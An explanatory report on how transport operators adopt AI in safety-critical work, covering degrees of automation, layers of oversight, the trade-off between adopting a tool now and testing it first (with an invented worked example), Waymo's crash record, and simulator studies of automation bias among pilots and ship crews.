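# Competitive pressure and oversight in the adoption of AI in safety-critical transport

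## What does a transport operator decide when it adopts AI?

Airlines, shipping companies, railways, robotaxi companies and air traffic services are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily work. AI is software that does things which usually take human intelligence, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, forecasting congestion or answering a question in plain language. Much of it uses machine learning, in which engineers fit the software to data instead of writing every rule by hand. An operator is the organisation that runs a transport service and is responsible for its daily safety. When an operator adopts AI, it decides which product to use, how much of a job to hand over, who will check the results and how soon to start.

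A task is safety-critical if an error in it can directly lead to death, serious injury or major damage. Steering a ferry is safety-critical, unlike answering a complaint about a late one. Many cases are less clear because the label applies to the task, and the same software can be used for both kinds of task. One use of AI in transport listed in the OECD's *AI in mobility* is predictive maintenance, in which software looks for early signs of failure in trains, road vehicles and infrastructure. A railway that uses these forecasts to order spare parts risks some money, but a wrong forecast can kill passengers if the railway relies on it to postpone a brake inspection.

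### Who takes the decision

The operator seldom decides alone. A manufacturer designs the aircraft, ship or car, which determines what an AI system can control. A software supplier often writes the AI and may keep changing it after the sale. A regulator, the public body that sets and enforces safety rules, decides what the operator may do with the AI.

Several of these parties are jointly studying a ship whose bridge, the room from which officers steer, would at times have nobody on it. The South Korean company Polaris Shipping signed an agreement for the concept study with a shipbuilder (HD Hyundai Heavy Industries), a supplier of autonomous navigation software (Avikus) and ABS, a classification society, which is a private body that checks ships against technical rules, according to The Maritime Executive's *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge*. The Maritime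 Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* notes that most recent ventures in AI navigation have aimed only to help the people on the bridge. A government would have to allow such a ship to sail, but none has signed the agreement.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and aircraft makers, and it also runs the US air traffic service. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that the agency recently gave a young company, Air Space Intelligence, an $875 million contract for a system to manage routes and congestion across US airspace. Because the FAA is both the regulator and the operator adopting the system, one part of the agency has to oversee another.

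### Four degrees of use

Uses of AI in transport fall into four degrees, according to what people still do themselves.

| Degree of use | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Prepares documents, forecasts or schedules away from the live operation | Correct, use or discard them |
| Decision support | Recommends an action | Accept or reject the advice, then act |
| Action under human supervision | Controls a vehicle or traffic | Watch, and step in when necessary |
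| Action without human supervision | Controls a vehicle or traffic | Set limits beforehand, help on request, review afterwards |

The European Union's aviation regulator has a similar scale (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time.

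Crew scheduling is office work, but it can affect safety. In October 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight, a supplier of flight-planning software, launched AI agents for airlines. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with limited supervision. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agents will at first handle crew scheduling and disruption management, which means reassigning crews and aircraft after a storm or a breakdown. The agents don't fly aircraft, but a roster that leaves pilots short of sleep is a hazard, so an airline that let the agents publish rosters unchecked would be giving them much more than office work.

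Decision support is AI that recommends an action which a person may accept or reject. The National Academies' *The Power and Promise of AI* (2026) likewise says that the tool may present alternatives or recommend one, but only the human acts. Since 2021, Alaska Airlines has used a decision-support tool called Flyways AI, made by the company that the FAA has now hired. The airline's dispatchers plan routes from the ground and, under US rules, share responsibility for each flight with its captain. Flyways combines data on traffic, wind and weather, predicts how conditions will develop and suggests more efficient routes, which the dispatcher can accept or reject. Alaska told Rose that this saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, but that is the airline's own estimate and doesn't measure any effect on accidents.

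The Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* is an example of AI acting under human supervision. It carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima, through congested waters with many reefs. Its navigation system can detect other vessels, plan a course around them and steer, and it entered commercial service in December 2025, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). The foundation, a Japanese charity that leads the programme behind the ship, describes the automation as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for cars, which means that the system needs no human intervention within a designated area and under certain conditions. However, an experienced crew stays aboard and can take over by hand, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial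 Service in Japan*. The technical level of the equipment is therefore a poor guide to its degree of use, which depends on what the crew do during a crossing.

AI already routinely drives cars without human supervision on some American roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

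Remote assistants still have a part in those rides. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer the driving software's requests for information rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their answers. The person advises and the machine acts, which is the reverse of decision support. Senator Markey's office, which examined remote assistance at seven companies, reported that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal accident investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

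Aviation has not gone as far. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that explores operations in which the human is remote or absent, but its other examples of current work mostly involve assisting pilots and controllers.

### How a tool changes degree without a new purchase

An operator can move from using AI as decision support to letting it act almost unsupervised without buying anything new. In Alaska Airlines' first six-month trial of Flyways, dispatchers accepted 32% of the software's route recommendations, according to Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*. They turned down about two in three, so they were still choosing the routes. But at an airline where such software had given good advice for some years, busy dispatchers might accept almost every route without looking at the weather behind it. The software would then be choosing the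 routes, though neither it nor the contract nor the job descriptions had changed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong, makes this drift more likely.

A manager would have trouble telling from the acceptance rate whether dispatchers still check the AI's advice. A rate near 100% could mean that they have stopped checking, or that they check every route and the advice has become very good. To tell these apart, the airline would have to find out whether its dispatchers still catch the bad suggestions.

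EASA's qualification requirements for a tool depend on whether people check its output. If people verify the output fully and independently, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its job. If staff rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. Under this approach, an airline whose dispatchers stop checking faces a new approval question even though the software hasn't changed, but someone has to notice that the checking has stopped before the airline can address it.

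Some moves are deliberate. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the ferry's operator, Kokusai Ryobi Ferry, intends to make full use of the autonomous functions once its crew know the system better. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes two centres the programme has built on land, which can monitor and support several ships at once. This allows some supervision to move from ship to shore.

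The software can change too. The National Academies expect that future decision-support tools may update themselves as new data arrive, changing the actions they recommend. A tool could therefore behave somewhat differently a few months after an operator tests it.

### The layers of oversight

Oversight is the checking of decisions by someone with the power to stop or change them. It is internal when the operator's own staff do it, and external when a regulator, certifier, insurer or court does.

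The nearest layer of oversight is the supervisor on shift, such as the captain, the chief dispatcher or the person in charge of a control room. Supervisors can act within seconds if they understand what is happening, but often they don't. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) points out that someone may be formally responsible for an automated decision but lack the time, information or technical means to change it. In *The transformation of maritime operations*, Molloy (2025) sees the same gap in shipping, where rule-makers and designers count on crews to catch faulty software behaviour but pay too little attention to making that possible.

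A safety management system supports the supervisor. It is an organisation's formal procedures for finding hazards, assessing and controlling risks, and checking that the controls work. The definition from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reproduced in SKYbrary's *Safety Management System*, also includes structures and accountabilities, so that named people answer for each part. For a route tool, staff following these procedures would ask, for example, what happens if the weather data are an hour old, and who would find out.

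This work draws on two sources of evidence. The first is shadow operation, in which the operator runs the AI on live data without letting its output affect operations, then compares that output with what people decided. This can expose bad advice at no risk to passengers, but it cannot show how dispatchers will behave once they see the advice, and someone must still work out who was right when the software and the dispatcher disagree. The second is in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting safety data once the system is in use.

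The first external layer is the certifier, a government agency or a private body such as a classification society, which examines a product or an organisation against a standard. An applicant can present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a ferry with a crew aboard therefore does not cover the same ferry without a crew. Molloy recommends safety cases for autonomous ships because detailed, prescriptive rules suit AI badly, and shipping is turning to standards that state a goal and leave the method open. Many in the industry have never worked that way, which has delayed approval even for trials.

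Countries and industries differ on when the certifier must do its work. Under approval before use, a system stays out of service until an outside body has passed it, as Japan requires for autonomous ships. The *Olympia Dream Seto* passed a first inspection in July 2025, which allowed automated navigation only with human intervention in every task, and a second in December, which removed that condition. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards. The United States treats new cars this way, and its road safety agency can order a recall if it finds a defect. Under delegated certification, which lies between the two, the regulator lets employees of the regulated company make some approval findings on its behalf, as the FAA does with aircraft makers. Approval before use delays good systems as well as bad ones. Self-certification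 gets both to the public sooner, but a customer may be the first outsider to discover a fault. Delegation gives the regulator access to expertise it lacks, but it leaves engineers judging their own employer's work.

The regulator is often also the certifier, but its job continues after approval. It inspects and fines operators, and it can ground a fleet or withdraw a licence. It cannot watch every decision, so in aviation it focuses much of its attention on whether the operator's own procedures work. ICAO's *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* includes guidance for states on overseeing the systems that operators run.

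Accident investigators begin work after something has gone wrong. Most cannot order changes, so strictly speaking they provide facts for oversight rather than exercise it. Those facts can be hard to get any other way, because investigators can demand records that a company would not publish.

An insurer can act before an accident by raising the price of cover, attaching conditions or refusing cover, and it pays claims afterwards. Insurers have little claims history for new technology, and the Japanese ship programme still has to develop an insurance framework, according to The Nippon Foundation. A court usually acts last and decides who pays for the harm, sometimes years later, when the operator may already have replaced the software.

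### What is at stake in the timing

An operator that delays adopting a system can give up profit, market position and safety benefits. Alaska Airlines would have missed large fuel savings by waiting. The ferry company is under pressure from a shortage of crew, in a country where some 400 inhabited islands depend on sea routes. On safety, the Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* attributes about 80% of marine accidents to human error and predicts that crewless navigation will reduce such error.

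That percentage doesn't measure how many accidents AI would prevent, because software makes its own errors and accident statistics leave out the collisions that alert officers prevented. The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026) reported that research by the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, found that technology can shift risk rather than remove it. An operator that adopts AI before it knows where the risk has shifted can injure or kill people with a system that another year of testing would have corrected.

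An operator bears only part of the loss from adopting AI too late or too early. If a robotaxi company delays a car that is safer than a human driver, it loses fares, but the pedestrians the car would not have hit lose far more and never learn that the delay harmed them. If the company launches too soon, it may pay damages and higher insurance premiums, but passengers and people on the street suffer the injuries. One company's crash can also hurt its competitors, including those that chose to wait, by turning the public or the regulator against driverless cars in general.

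## What does it cost to wait?

An airline or shipping company that waits to adopt AI can check its own accounts for lost savings and customers. The accidents that a good system would have prevented are harder to see, because nobody records which ones they were.

### Lost savings

Transport companies publish few measurements of what AI saves them. Most available figures come from surveys, and many of the organisations behind them sell AI or advice about it.

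In 2025, the research firm Thetius surveyed the shipping industry with Marcura, which sells maritime technology, including an AI tool that checks shipping contracts. Marcura's *Beyond the Hype* reports that, of more than 130 respondents, 82% were optimistic about AI in shipping and 81% were running pilot projects, but only 11% had formal policies for scaling up. The survey also found that 37% had seen AI fail. The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2025) describes these as failures in the respondents' own organisations. *Research finds maritime professionals rejecting full AI adoption*, published by IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, describes projects "failing or causing harm", so the figure could include both abandoned trials and damaged ships.

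None of those percentages measures a saving. Offshore Energy's *Implementation reality vs. optimism* does report one sum of money, but it comes from a vendor and concerns office work rather than ship operation. Marcura says its contract tool helped a bulk shipping company avoid potential losses of over $120,000 by finding four clauses missing from a draft agreement.

A January 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG and Alpega, a logistics company, came closer to measuring gains. BCG's *AI Expectations Rise in Logistics* (2026) reports that about 40% of logistics providers had moved beyond pilots. Only 13% of the 84 respondents from logistics providers, or about 11 people, reported measurable value such as lower unit costs. These respondents included people at trucking, ocean and air carriers. Nearly 80% gave cost and efficiency as a main reason for adopting AI, so most of these companies were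 still hoping for the savings.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, has similar adoption figures. In *AI Takes Flight*, its chief information and data officer, Kim Macaulay, said that about 83% of airlines were adopting AI broadly, 63% of them in core operations, and that 79% had made it a top priority. Macaulay gave no sample size, and the figures describe activity and intentions rather than results. Fuel makes up 25–30% of an airline's operating costs, so a small saving would be worth a lot. But Macaulay called AI for fuel efficiency in flight operations "relatively immature" and noted that most advanced planning systems already search for the cheapest route without it. An airline considering a tool like Alaska's should therefore count only what the tool saves beyond its present software.

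The largest figure for railways is a projection from McKinsey's *The journey toward AI-enabled railway companies* (2024), written with the International Union of Railways, that wider adoption of AI could be worth $13 billion to $22 billion a year worldwide. *Rail Pulse Check H2/2025* (2026), from another consultancy, H&Z, found that more than half of European rail executives expected AI to have a major effect on their business, but few organisations had fully built it into their core operations.

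Truck fleets use AI mainly in the office. FleetOwner's *AI execution gap* reports a 2026 survey by Fleet Advantage, a truck-leasing company, in which 87.1% of private fleets used generative AI and none used computer vision. The article gives no sample size, but most of its percentages fit a sample of 31 (27 out of 31 is 87.1%, and 22 out of 31 is the 71% who had trouble integrating their data). If so, one fleet's answer would shift each result by about three points.

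Some operators save money with AI, and they lose those savings if they wait. But a particular railway or airline can't work out from these surveys how much waiting would cost it. It would learn more by running the tool in shadow operation and calculating the difference in cost between the tool's choices and those of its staff.

### Lost position against rivals

Operators also adopt AI because others are doing so. According to IIMS, the traditionally slow shipping industry has moved quickly partly because companies are under growing pressure to show that they are keeping pace with industry leaders. BCG says logistics companies face the same pressure from investors, and need to show credible progress with AI to avoid "being perceived as falling behind".

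In BCG's survey, more than 40% of the 98 shippers (companies that pay to have goods moved) considered AI when choosing a logistics provider, but fewer than 10% required it. In early 2026, a carrier would seldom have lost a contract only because it lacked AI, though it might have lost a close contest.

Consultancies make the stronger claim that early adopters are already increasing their lead over everyone else. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The industrial AI divide* bases this partly on a survey in which 12% of chief executives in transport, aviation and car-making said that, by their own account, AI had produced revenue gains above 20%. BCG makes a similar claim about 13% of respondents in its survey. Both firms sell advice to companies that are afraid of falling behind. Large logistics companies were also well ahead of small ones in adopting AI and may have been growing faster anyway, and a survey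 taken at one moment cannot show whether AI caused the growth.

Wording can add to that fear. The *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Transportation* (2026) from Cisco, which sells networking equipment, calls adoption in transport "established and broad" but gives a figure of 15% for mature deployment at scale. A manager who reads only the quoted phrase may overestimate how far ahead rival companies are.

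Operators' wish to be seen keeping up therefore seems better documented than any loss of business from waiting. A shipping company can easily appear to keep up by announcing a pilot project in voyage planning without changing anything on the bridge, which may be one reason pilot projects are so much more common than policies for scaling up. Waiting also has commercial advantages, since a late adopter can learn from other companies' failures and often pays less. Whether rivalry leads operators to take risks with safety is a separate question with its own evidence.

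### Accidents that a good system would have prevented

The best-known argument that waiting leads to more deaths is about driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared two policies. One allows driverless cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they are 75% or 90% safer. The researchers modelled road deaths in 500 scenarios that differed in how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

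Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the researchers' finding that releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions they tried, and in the short term under nearly all of them. Over 30 years, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

This result has two causes. First, so many people die on the roads that even a small safety improvement saves many lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then the head of the US road safety agency, as saying that 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If every car had been 10% safer that year, about 3,500 of them would have lived. Second, cars that are on the road earlier improve faster, so the early-release policy also reaches the 90% mark sooner.

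If a car is 10% safer and releasing it early would speed up its improvement, the case for early release follows almost automatically, but either condition can fail. Early release can slow progress if it leads to a shocking crash, as it did for two companies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Each crash damaged public confidence and helped end the company's programme.

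Knowing that the car is 10% safer is the harder problem. RAND itself had concluded in 2016 that proving a driverless car's safety could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). A company cannot drive that far before launch, so it has to decide on weaker evidence.

### Waymo's crash record

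Waymo has now driven far enough to provide much better evidence, although only about its own cars. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
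| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% rests on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to the federal road safety agency, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it counts police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Since people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

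The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes that driverless-car companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. For each of 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

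The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and the two were about equal in Austin, though Waymo had driven few miles there. The researchers had to make subjective judgements about descriptions that gave little detail, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. They could not make the same comparison for its competitors because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that this leaves no common yardstick for comparing safety claims.

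Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with no passenger. Empty cars have nobody inside to hurt, so those miles make Waymo's injury figures look better. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. But an empty car can still hit a pedestrian, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The IIHS figure of 68% also includes crashes that injured nobody. Empty cars can therefore explain part of the gap in injuries, but not most of the gap in crashes.

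The human average is a low standard because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people really drive, but warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Old cars also account for part of the human rate. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, allowed for this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models driven by people. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of those newer cars, and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

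Koopman also objects that Waymo keeps changing its software, so a record from several years may not describe the version now on the road. He would restart the count after each major update. This is a serious problem for predicting next year's crashes. In December 2025, Waymo had to recall its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings of George Mason University adds that remote staff may be contributing to the good record. If so, the figures describe the cars and the remote staff together, and Waymo could not rely on those figures if it cut the number of staff.

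Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though not directly responsible for either, while Americans on average drive about 80 million miles per death. Waymo's apparently higher rate could easily be due to chance, because a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would average 1.6 deaths over that distance and would have two or more nearly half the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Koopman estimates that this would take around 2 billion miles.

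Robotaxis could also increase total driving. At Waymo's reported rates, each new robotaxi mile adds about 18% as many injury crashes as an average human-driven mile. Injury crashes therefore fall overall if more than about 18% of robotaxi miles replace human driving, but rise if nearly all are extra trips or driving without passengers.

Some people would object even if all the numbers were right. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier relays the argument that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a trial by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both this argument and the statistical one compelling. The comparison is strongest for pedestrians, who never agreed to take part. It is a weaker reason for delay once there is good evidence of benefit, because waiting then also exposes people to a danger they didn't choose.

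On this record, delaying Waymo's present system on the streets where it already operates would lead to many avoidable injuries. The two injury rates differ by 3.1 crashes per million miles, so a year's delay to a fleet driving 100 million miles would mean about 310 more injury crashes, if those miles replaced human driving. However, the record doesn't test RAND's proposal, because Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, didn't open its driverless service to the public until 2020, and now improves on human drivers by far more than 10%. The figure also doesn't apply to airlines, where crashes are already so rare that a new tool could prevent only a few, and no airline could detect the improvement by counting them.

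### Adopting now or testing first

Most operators have to choose without a record like Waymo's. In an invented example, a fleet has 20 incidents a year, and a supplier offers it an AI tool. A good tool would cut incidents to 16 a year, while a bad one would raise them to 30. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the tool is good. Either way, the tool earns $5 million a year while in use.

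Suppose first that the operator cannot go back once it has adopted the tool. If it adopts now, it can expect 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 30 = 20.2 incidents a year, or 202 over ten years, and earns $50 million. The tool will probably improve safety, but the expected number of incidents rises slightly because a bad tool would add more incidents than a good one would prevent.

The operator could instead run the tool in shadow operation for a year and adopt it only if it is good. The test year has 20 incidents and no earnings. If the tool is good, the next nine years have 16 incidents each, for a total of 164. If it is bad, the fleet stays at 20 a year, for a total of 200. With a 0.7 probability that the tool is good, the expected number of incidents is 0.7 × 164 + 0.3 × 200 = 174.8, and expected earnings are 0.7 × $45 million = $31.5 million.

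| Choice | Expected incidents in ten years | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 200 | $0 |
| Adopt now, with no way back | 202 | $50 million |
| Test for a year, adopt only if good | 174.8 | $31.5 million |
| Adopt now, drop after a year if bad | 175 | $36.5 million |

Testing first prevents 27.2 incidents and costs the operator $18.5 million, or about $0.68 million per incident prevented. An operator that pays less than that for each incident saves money by adopting immediately. If each incident does $2 million of harm and the operator pays $0.5 million of it, the extra incidents cost the operator $13.6 million, which is less than the cost of testing, but they cost everyone together $54.4 million. Managers could therefore be careful with their figures and still choose the more dangerous option. How much of the harm an operator pays for depends on liability and insurance.

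The example assumes that a year of shadow operation always exposes a bad tool. Real tests are less reliable, partly because staff may behave differently once they can see the advice. If the test caught only half of the bad tools, it would still prevent 13.7 incidents compared with adopting at once. The break-even point would rise to about $0.86 million per incident, so an operator would need to bear somewhat more of the harm for the test to be worthwhile.

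The result changes much more in the last row of the table, where the operator adopts immediately, finds out within a year whether the tool is good, and drops it if it is bad. It can expect 175 incidents, only 0.2 more than if it had tested first, and it earns $5 million more. Testing first would be the better choice only if each incident cost the operator more than $25 million.

A good tool would prevent 4 incidents during a year's wait. The tool has a 0.7 probability of being good, so waiting means an expected 2.8 incidents that adoption would have prevented. A bad tool, with a probability of 0.3, would cause 10 extra incidents a year. If adoption is irreversible, waiting avoids ten years of a bad tool, or an expected 30 incidents. If the operator can drop the tool after a year, waiting avoids only one bad year, or an expected 3 incidents. That is barely more than 2.8, so there is little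 reason to wait.

### Why adoption is hard to reverse

An operator can switch off a route-planning tool in an afternoon if its dispatchers still plan routes themselves, but not if it has dismissed them. In shipping, much of the expected saving comes from cutting the crew who would have to return if the automation were switched off. *Autonomous shipping industry survey 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Roland Berger, found that commercial respondents named crew reductions more often than any other benefit of automation. The survey covered just over 20 people at a trade fair, which is a small sample, but the motive is plausible because crews typically account for 30–40% of a ship's operating costs.

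Suppose the fleet in the example discovers after a year that its tool is bad, but has to keep using it for two more years while it hires and trains replacements. This delay removes most of the advantage of being able to go back. Compared with testing first, adopting now leads to 6.2 extra incidents instead of 0.2, and the break-even point falls from $25 million per incident to about $1.3 million.

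Keeping the staff on also costs money, but it can be worth it. If the operator spent $3 million to retain them through the first year, it would still expect to earn $2 million more than by testing first. But in this example there is a 70% chance that the tool turns out to be good, and then the spending looks like waste.

Staff who remain can also lose their skills. In the Thetius and Marcura survey, 66% of respondents worried that overreliance on AI would erode human skills and judgement. The survey measured concern rather than lost skill, but even a modest loss would matter. If a year without practice raised the fleet's incidents from 20 to 23 a year for the first two years after dropping the tool, adopting now would bring 2 extra incidents, and the break-even point would fall to $2.5 million.

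Adopting AI changes a company's procedures as well as its staff. BCG advises companies to redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing processes, because it sees more value in redesign. This may be good commercial advice, but a company that follows it no longer has its old way of working to fall back on. Many companies still have time to consider this. About half of the logistics providers in BCG's survey expected to retrain staff, while fewer than 30% expected AI to cut jobs soon.

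Going back also requires the operator to notice that something is wrong. An operator that expects 16 incidents a year and has 30 will probably notice within a year. If incidents were ten times rarer, a good tool would average 1.6 a year and a bad one 3, but the good tool would produce three or more in about one year out of five. Managers could easily blame three incidents in the first year on bad luck and keep the tool. Operators whose accidents are rare but severe, such as airlines, therefore have the most reason to test first, even when their contracts let them cancel at any time.

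## Does AI make operational decisions better or worse?

When accidents are too rare to show whether a new tool helps, researchers can put pilots or controllers in a simulator, show some of them a computer's advice and count the poor decisions in each group. Such experiments with transport staff are few and small, and some of the best measurements come from hospitals. Together, the transport and hospital studies suggest that people decide better or faster with good advice and often much worse with bad advice. A tool's effect therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how often somebody notices.

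### How advice goes wrong

Software tends to err on unusual cases. The data behind an airline's machine-learning tool may cover thousands of ordinary days and no volcanic ash cloud. A tool can also lack a fact that matters only on one day. Software also tends to err on hard cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment on steering ships apart, in which the researchers made the computer give wrong advice more often the closer two ships were going to pass. They thought this pattern highly plausible for imperfect automation in real use.

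A person using an AI system may accept its errors because of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides this bias into commission and omission errors. A dispatcher makes a commission error by sending a flight into a storm because the software recommended the route, and an omission error by overlooking a storm because no alert appeared. Indonesian authorities partly blamed automation bias for the Sriwijaya Air crash that killed 62 people in January 2021, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. The aircraft's autothrottle, which sets engine power, was faulty, and the pilots had not manually monitored the aircraft. The autothrottle was ordinary automation, not machine learning.

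People also reject correct advice, sometimes because it isn't what they would have done. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes two simulations, with 20 and 16 air traffic controllers. The researchers recorded how the controllers kept aircraft apart, trained a model on those choices and varied how closely its advice matched each controller's habits. Controllers responded better to advice that matched their preferred distance between aircraft. A supplier could use this to make a tool popular, but a controller who judges advice by its familiarity will reject some good solutions and accept some bad ones.

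Lastly, skill can fade until a person can no longer recognise an error. Autopilots have made flying safer by relieving pilots of tiring, continuous work, but automation can also reduce how often people cross-check information, according to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. People who check less also get less practice. Most of this evidence comes from older automation, so it is unclear how quickly dispatchers would lose their skills with newer tools. Lost skill would be harder to repair than inattention, because a dispatcher who has forgotten how to plan a route can miss the faults in a bad one even when studying it carefully.

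### Pilots choosing an airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to handle three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulation. In each one, the pilot had to choose an airport to divert to. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight, each with a different version of a tablet app:

- a plain table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance;
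- the same table with up to three recommended airports, available once the emergency began;
- the table with coloured warnings about each airport, which pilots could also consult during normal flight, but no recommendations;
- the warnings during normal flight, followed by recommendations in the emergency.

The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from machine learning. But the formula used so many criteria that, as with many machine-learning tools, a pilot could hardly work out why one airport ranked above another.

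In the last emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The app recommended nearby Hanover, which looked like an excellent choice, but the app had no data on traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it. The researchers had told the pilots that the app did not account for anything missing from its table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

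| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Warnings | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Warnings, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between six pilots and one is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but with such small groups its true size is very uncertain. The smaller increases in the other two groups could easily be chance. Two of the pilots with the plain table hadn't thought of traffic and avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer. So recommendations may have done some of their harm by giving pilots who hadn't thought about traffic a reason to pick Hanover. Both pilots in the recommendation group who did think of traffic had set the advice aside and worked out their own options.

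Even warnings without a recommendation seem to have swayed some pilots. The app marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots who saw the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words, but many who saw the red found it hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were safe.

The same app helped in the first emergency, an engine failure after take-off from Geneva. It recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice that 30 of the 32 pilots made. The three other groups decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots who had only the plain table, which is valuable in an aircraft with one working engine. But the group with warnings and no recommendations decided 99 seconds sooner, so the app didn't have to name an airport to save time. In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said that having so much information in one place helped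 most.

### Ships and trains

The largest favourable result comes from shipping. NorthStandard, a ship insurer, and Orca AI, a supplier of AI navigation support, studied 139 container ships that use Orca AI's system. Over almost 11 million nautical miles, serious close encounters with other vessels fell by 52%, according to Riviera's *NorthStandard study demonstrates AI navigation support benefits*. In congested waters, the reduction was 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and 18% around China and Japan.

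These figures compare ships after 10 to 12 months with the same ships during their first three months with the system, and Riviera mentions no control group of ships without it. If crews had more close encounters than usual while they were learning the system, part of the 52% would be a return to normal. Routes or seasons may also have changed. Orca AI has an interest in the result. The study still suggests that crews got better at avoiding other ships while using the system. An insurer with this many ships could test whether the system was the cause by installing it on half of a fleet first.

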